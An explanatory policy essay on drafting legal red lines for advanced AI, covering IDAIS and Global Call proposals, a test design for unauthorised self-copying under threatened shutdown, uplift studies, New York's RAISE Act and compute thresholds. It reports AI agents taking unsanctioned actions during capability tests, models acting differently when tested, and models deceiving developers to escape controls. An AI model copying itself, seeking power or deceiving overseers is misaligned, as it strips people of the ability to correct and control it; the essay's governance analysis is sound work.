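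The bill's age rule is broader than its ban. Providers would have to verify the age of every user of an AI chatbot, including adults who use it only for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets, and could not rely on the age or date of birth a user gives. The bill does not appear to have become law. Padilla was still describing a federal "regulatory void" when California's legislature passed SB 1119 at the end of August 2026.

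Stricter age checks stop more children but also burden more adults. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 19 million adult users and 1 million users under 18. A device signal wrongly treats 20% of the children as adults, often because they use a parent's phone, while an identity check misses only 5%. The identity check therefore protects 150,000 more children. But if 2% of adults lack a suitable document or refuse to provide one, it also shuts out 380,000 adults, or about five adults for every two additional children protected. Adults who comply must trust the company or a contractor with a record linking their identity to an account in which they may discuss their health or marriage.

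Identity checks are easier to justify for a service that sells sexual role-play than for a general assistant. Congress could require them only for the former and rely on an age signal from the device for the rest. A child using a parent's phone would still appear to be an adult, so general assistants would also need safeguards that work when the operator has the user's age wrong.

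## Proposed red lines for the most capable AI systems

California wrote its chatbot laws after children had died, but the red lines that scientists and campaigners propose for the most capable AI systems concern disasters that have not happened, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. The people drafting these red lines have few court rulings to learn from, and they may have no chance to amend the wording if the first version fails.

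### The Global Call and other lists

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have signed it. With less than four weeks left, governments do not appear to have reached an agreement.

The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This makes the appeal easy to sign, because people who fear autonomous weapons and people who fear manipulative chatbots don't have to agree on the wording of either ban. Some examples, such as the one against letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, are already close to being rules. Others depend on an undefined word. The example on hacking would prohibit the "uncontrolled" release of AI agents that can disrupt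 critical infrastructure, but a company that releases such an agent to paying customers would surely call the release controlled.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, had been more specific 18 months earlier. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

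- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The last red line protects the tests that the others depend on. IDAIS wants developers to prove that their systems will not cross the red lines, and governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds.

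Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in December 2025 at a closed workshop of the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports ideas that won notable support there, though not full consensus. One idea was to prohibit advanced models from interacting with large financial or cloud computing services, to keep them from acquiring resources for their own goals. Read literally, this would stop a company from letting an AI agent pay its suppliers or manage its website's servers.

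### Turning self-replication into a rule

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable action. It tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a spreadsheet program to finish a report might meet that definition.

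But copying is also routine for software. When many people use a chatbot at once, the provider's software automatically starts more copies of the model on more servers, and nobody approves each one. An AI agent that manages those servers and runs on the same model is copying itself. Agents also start other agents to split up long tasks. The IDAIS line requires human assistance as well as approval, so approving such copying in advance might not make it lawful.

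The words "able to" in the IDAIS line are also a problem, because whether a system can copy itself depends partly on its passwords and permissions. An agent with no access to its own trained parameters cannot copy them, but the same agent with an administrator's password may need only one command to do so. A test of the model alone therefore can't show whether a product built on it can copy itself, and a test of one product can't show whether the others can.

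A rule could instead depend on what the system does in a test:

> A provider may not release an AI system if, in the authority's tests, the system starts a working copy of itself on a computer that no person has authorised for that purpose, or starts more copies than a person has authorised. Authorisation that the system obtained by deception does not count.

A working copy would mean a program that runs the system's trained parameters, or a slightly altered version of them, and can continue the system's work. To test for unauthorised copying, the authority could give an agent a long task on an isolated network, authorise three copies, and leave the password to an extra server in a file. It could then tell the agent that it will be shut down before the task is finished. The authority could check the server logs for a fourth copy or any use of the extra server, without having to judge what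 the agent intended.

| Practice | "No AI system may copy itself" | The narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts 40 more copies of itself at rush hour, within a limit of 100 | Banned | Allowed |
| Agent divides a task among ten authorised copies | Banned | Allowed |
| Engineer backs up a model | Allowed: a person makes the copy | Allowed |
| Model writes training code for its successor | Unclear: the successor may not be a copy | Allowed |
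| Agent copies itself to a server that nobody authorised | Banned | Banned if it happens in a test |
| Agent tricks an employee into authorising the copy | Banned | Banned if it happens in a test |

The narrower rule still has weaknesses. If an agent stays within its limits in 1,000 independent test runs, the authority can be 95% confident only that the agent breaks them in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs. A product that performs a million similar tasks a day could therefore break them up to about 3,000 times daily. An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The isolated network also has to be secure. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite accounts from July 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. Britain's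 AI Security Institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

The IDAIS line also forbids a system to improve itself, and this part is much harder to test. The ban also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which describes much AI-assisted model training. A developer whose model writes training code, grades another model's answers or produces its practice examples is already using AI to make better AI. The Future Society reports that workshop participants thought any limit on this continuous process would be contentious because it has already begun.

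The participants also discussed banning systems that update their own parameters while in use. Such updates are easy to detect but only loosely related to the danger. The ban would cover a spam filter that learns from each message a user marks as junk, but not a model that spends a month designing its successor, because that model's parameters never change. A drafter could instead require a named person to approve the purpose and size of every large training run. That would be a condition rather than a ban, and the person might approve whatever the model recommended.

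### Telling weapons help from biology teaching

If a rule banned AI systems from helping anyone make a biological weapon, a provider could be sure of complying only by refusing to teach microbiology, because almost any knowledge of the subject could help a little. A student who asks how viruses enter cells is learning something a weapon-maker also has to know, and so is a vaccine researcher who asks why a culture died.

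IDAIS avoids this with the word "substantially", which makes its red line depend on how much difference the system makes. Researchers can measure that with an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without AI. The Future Society recommends such studies for manipulation, and the same design works for weapons if participants do harmless substitute tasks that require similar skills.

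In a hypothetical study, 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with ordinary reference materials, and another 100 attempt it with the same materials plus an AI system. Ten people in the first group succeed and 25 in the second, a difference of 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. If the law bans systems that raise the success rate by more than 10 points, the study cannot establish whether this system is legal. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take more than 400 people per group, and the developer might have a new model ready before the study ended.

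The rule also has to specify what the AI system is compared with. If the comparison group may use other companies' AI systems, a dangerous model becomes lawful as soon as a competitor releases an equally dangerous one. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, handles this well. Its amended text covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but excludes information that the public can already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind most chatbots. The exclusion therefore applies to a textbook explanation of viruses but not to an answer available only from rival chatbots.

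The exemption should not cover a system that assembles scattered public facts into a working plan and corrects the user's mistakes, because nobody has published the facts in a similar form. The phrase "expert-level" is less clear, since it could mean advice that an expert would give or advice that lets a novice perform like an expert.

A testable weapons rule could combine the two ideas:

> A provider may not release an AI system if novices using it with its safeguards active have a success rate on the authority's test tasks more than ten percentage points higher than that of novices using only non-AI sources.

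This rule would let the system teach biology, as long as the teaching did not make novices much better at the tasks. But the ten-point threshold is arbitrary, and the rule ignores help to experts, who may be fewer but more dangerous. The authority would also have to keep some tasks secret, because a detailed public list of what matters for a weapon would help someone build one. Providers would then know only in general terms what the law forbids.

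### The ban New York passed

New York came close to enacting a much more general red line. In June 2025 its legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025), by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. One sentence of the bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model (one of the most heavily trained models) if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

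Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. If a person misused the model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

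The definition of critical harm was fairly precise, but "unreasonable risk" was vague. Courts often judge negligence partly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard saves 0.05 lives on average, worth $500,000 at $10 million per life, and leaving it out looks reasonable. If the disaster would kill a million people, the safeguard saves 50 lives on average, worth $500 million, and leaving it out looks unreasonable. Nobody knows which death toll is right, or whether the chance is 1 in 10,000.

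"Deploy" covered public release and also the developer's own use of a model, unless that use was to develop or evaluate the same model, evaluate other frontier models, or comply with the law. The exceptions did not include using one model to develop another, so a laboratory that used a finished model to build its successor was arguably deploying the finished model, and would have broken the law if this created an unreasonable risk. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's clause-by-clause reading, Mowshowitz (2025) took deployment to mean giving outsiders access, so even careful readers could miss how far the ban extended.

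### What the governor signed

Governor Kathy Hochul responded in December 2025 by proposing to replace the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the Act that month on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back some of what she had removed, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but not the ban. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

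| | Bill as passed | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Unlawful to deploy if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Lawful if the developer follows its own published safety framework and the disclosure rules |
| Size of the harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
| Developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment, with exceptions | Does not count, but the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments |
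| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million, and court orders | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon and that its filters are easy to bypass. Under the bill as passed, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release. Under the amended law, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment, and the consequences of a release depend on the developer's own framework. If the developer committed in its framework not to release such a model, releasing it can cost the company $1 million. If it committed only to having managers weigh the risks and benefits, and they do, the release is lawful.

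The amended law therefore makes companies' voluntary red lines enforceable, which The Future Society also recommends. However, it penalises a company that breaks a firm promise but not one that promises little. Publicity may partly counteract the incentive to promise little, because a large developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

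New York's amendment to the RAISE Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. Although worded like a ban, this is only a condition, since any company can file the form. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid share.

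### The case for and against the ban

The sponsors' main argument was that competition pushes companies to do less safety testing. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, gives the example of a company that spends six months on safety tests, loses customers to a rival that spends three, and cuts its own tests to three months the next time. A legal minimum that binds both companies removes the reward for testing less. Bores described the ban as covering models that a company's own tests show to be too dangerous. The bill's text was stricter, because it would also have covered a dangerous model whose developer had missed the danger through poor testing.

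Opponents objected mainly to the bill's wording. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that the bill gave no criteria for deciding when a risk exists or which safeguards are appropriate, so developers would learn what the law required only when the state sued them. He also argued that developers cannot foresee how others will use a general-purpose model. The AI Alliance, which campaigned on behalf of open-source developers, called the standard subjective and pointed out that these developers cannot control how people use a model they have given away.

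Supporters replied that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar legal standard and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, also quoted OpenAI's early 2025 finding that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If a company can reach that conclusion, the risk is at least partly measurable. Ebers's point about strangers is weaker than his point about criteria, because the bill excluded unforeseeable misuse and misuse that reasonable precautions could not have prevented.

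The most influential argument seems to have been about uniform rules rather than the ban's wording. Lobbyists told the state that companies needed consistent rules across the country, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and the trade group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Uniform rules do save companies money, but California's law had no such ban, so this argument would have counted against any ban New York proposed, however well drafted.

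The legislature could have kept the ban and answered the complaint about criteria with a safe harbour. The law would have presumed that a developer had made the risk reasonable if it passed listed tests, had an outside evaluator repeat them and fixed the faults. The state would have had to update the list often, and companies would have lobbied to keep it short. Such evaluations also do not yet have recognised standards or certified auditors, according to NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026).

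### Whether courts can handle fuzzy definitions

Courts send people to prison every day under laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" and "reckless". In the essay *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT therefore asks whether it matters if a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, also has a fuzzy definition.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that ordinary law can tolerate mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic for a few people, and a higher court can correct it. A ban on AI that "could lead to human extinction" can't be clarified through a test case, because the only conclusive proof that a system falls under it is human extinction. The lawyer also expects such a ban to rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies would then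 treat it as they treat the rules on tax evasion, staying just within the law while defeating most of its purpose.

This reply is convincing about bans that depend on an outcome, but a fuzzy ban can also depend on a risk, which courts can act on before anyone is hurt. The RAISE Act as passed would have allowed that. The lawyer also overstates how weak the EU's bans are, since the ones on emotion recognition and face scraping require no proof of harm.

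Speed is a more serious problem for courts. A judge might need months to hear experts disagree about whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and by then millions of people could be using it. If the developer has published the trained parameters, a court order cannot recall them. A vague standard is therefore tolerable when someone must apply it before the model can be released, but much less so when the release doesn't have to wait.

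One lawyer recommends precise thresholds like those in nuclear arms control. Inspectors look for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and export rules apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Governments can use these thresholds to act long before anyone has built a weapon. The thresholds have stayed useful for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, but AI has no equally stable quantity.

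### Banning superintelligence through compute

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the most capable people in most or all fields. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Inspectors cannot test for superintelligence before it exists, and testing afterwards may be too late, so a treaty needs a proxy for it.

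The usual proxy for ability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute correlates roughly with ability, and the developer can estimate it before training begins. Large amounts of compute also require many specialised chips, which governments can track.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, based a draft treaty on this proxy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of runs above 10^22, and place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under supervision. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so a developer working in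 secret would have to assemble many more chips than the unsupervised limit.

A cap this low deliberately bans more than the dangerous models. It would stop a company from training a large model for translation or drug research even if the model had no prospect of escaping human control. The cap's defenders accept this because they think nobody can reliably tell in advance which large models will be dangerous.

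### How a compute threshold ages

The plutonium comparison fails because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* in *t* years, or about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The estimate is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

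| Time from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest rate, a law that keeps its threshold at 10^26 for two years will miss models that match the abilities of the original 10^26 models with a ninth of the compute. At the sixfold rate, the draft treaty's much stricter cap of 10^24 would allow models as capable as today's 10^26 models after about two years and seven months.

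The draft treaty tries to keep its cap from becoming outdated by also restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. This might keep the cap useful for considerably longer, but it would require a second definition, of the restricted research, that is harder to write than the first. For example, a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers makes AI training cheaper but also improves weather forecasts. Without the restriction, a treaty body would have to lower the cap about sixfold every year. Each reduction would cover more developers, who would have fewer resources for hiding their work, but there would also be less reason to regulate them.

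Under New York's law, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Mowshowitz thought that probably only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was above this threshold. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer under the law, but it does not have to publish transparency reports for models below it. Outsiders who suspect that a model is above the threshold will usually have to rely on the developer's figures.

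The bill as passed had a further weakness, because it covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million. At 10^18 operations per dollar, that sum buys 10^26 operations, which is the bill's other threshold. If the price of compute halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applies. Cheaper chips would thus have raised the effective threshold when better methods were already making it too high. The amendment removed the cost condition but assigned the main duties to companies according to revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that has hardly begun to sell anything would not have them.

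### Compute, tests and observed behaviour

A red line for advanced AI can use compute, a capability test or the system's observed behaviour as its trigger.

| | Compute | Capability test | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest moment it can apply | Before training | After training, before release | After the system has acted |
| Evidence | Chip records and the developer's figures | Test results | Logs and incident reports |
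| Catches by mistake | Large but harmless models | Models that know a dangerous subject but refuse to help | Harmless faults that look like disobedience |
| Misses | Small, efficient models | Abilities that the testers did not find or the model hid | Dangerous systems that have not misbehaved yet |
| Effect of time | Ages quickly | Ages as people find new tricks and tools | Ages slowly |

A red line based on observed behaviour does not require developers to prove that a language model is incapable of something. No developer can prove that, which is why California's vetoed chatbot bill was so strict. Observed behaviour is the weakest basis for preventing an irreversible disaster, because the first behaviour observed may be the disaster. But smaller incidents often come first, and a rule can cover those too.

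New York's amendment narrowed the duty to report models that act autonomously. The bill as passed required a developer to report a model that acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers because of a badly written instruction might fall under neither clause. A report also has no automatic consequence, so the developer can keep the model running.

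Because the triggers fail in different ways, a law could use each for a different decision. Models above a compute threshold would need testing, as would any model below it that matched the scores of one above it. The test results would determine whether the developer may release the model. If a model did something the law lists, such as copying itself without authorisation, the developer would have to suspend it until the authority had investigated. An out-of-date compute threshold would then do less damage, because it would not determine by itself which models are legal.

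Even this arrangement would not fully cover the testing stage. The agents described in the July 2026 accounts took their unsanctioned actions during capability tests, which developers can run before a release. Both versions of the RAISE Act exclude evaluation from their definitions of deployment, which is sensible because a law should not ban the tests it relies on. A separate rule on secure testing would have to cover that stage.

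### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Campaigners often present international red lines as an extension of what countries already do. Schwab and colleagues checked this by reading the laws, guidelines and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They chose places without a developer of the most advanced models, which excluded the United States and China.

Of the 127 prohibitions recorded, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect, although international campaigners mostly want developers to prove before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability.

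The subjects differ as well. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. More than half of the provisions on the most severe dangers concern loss of control, and nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the largest body of binding AI bans in the survey, is mostly about surveillance and rights, while the international debate is mostly about catastrophes. Eight of the Article 5 prohibitions, including those on face scraping and live face recognition, fall outside the six areas on which the Global Call's workshops converged.

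The gap on weapons is narrower than the count suggests, because the survey left out general laws that do not address AI, as well as everything about defence and national security. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in many countries, whatever tools the criminal uses, but these countries do not require AI developers to find out whether their models would help someone make one. The counts also depend on how the survey divided the texts, since it normally treated each section of a law as one record.

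The survey's findings on enforcement may be more useful to a drafter than its list of subjects. About 56% of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach. Of those that do, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor, such as the returning officer at an election in Singapore. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close domestic gaps before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. A good first step would be to name an outside monitor for each existing ban, because that requires neither a treaty nor a definition of superintelligence.
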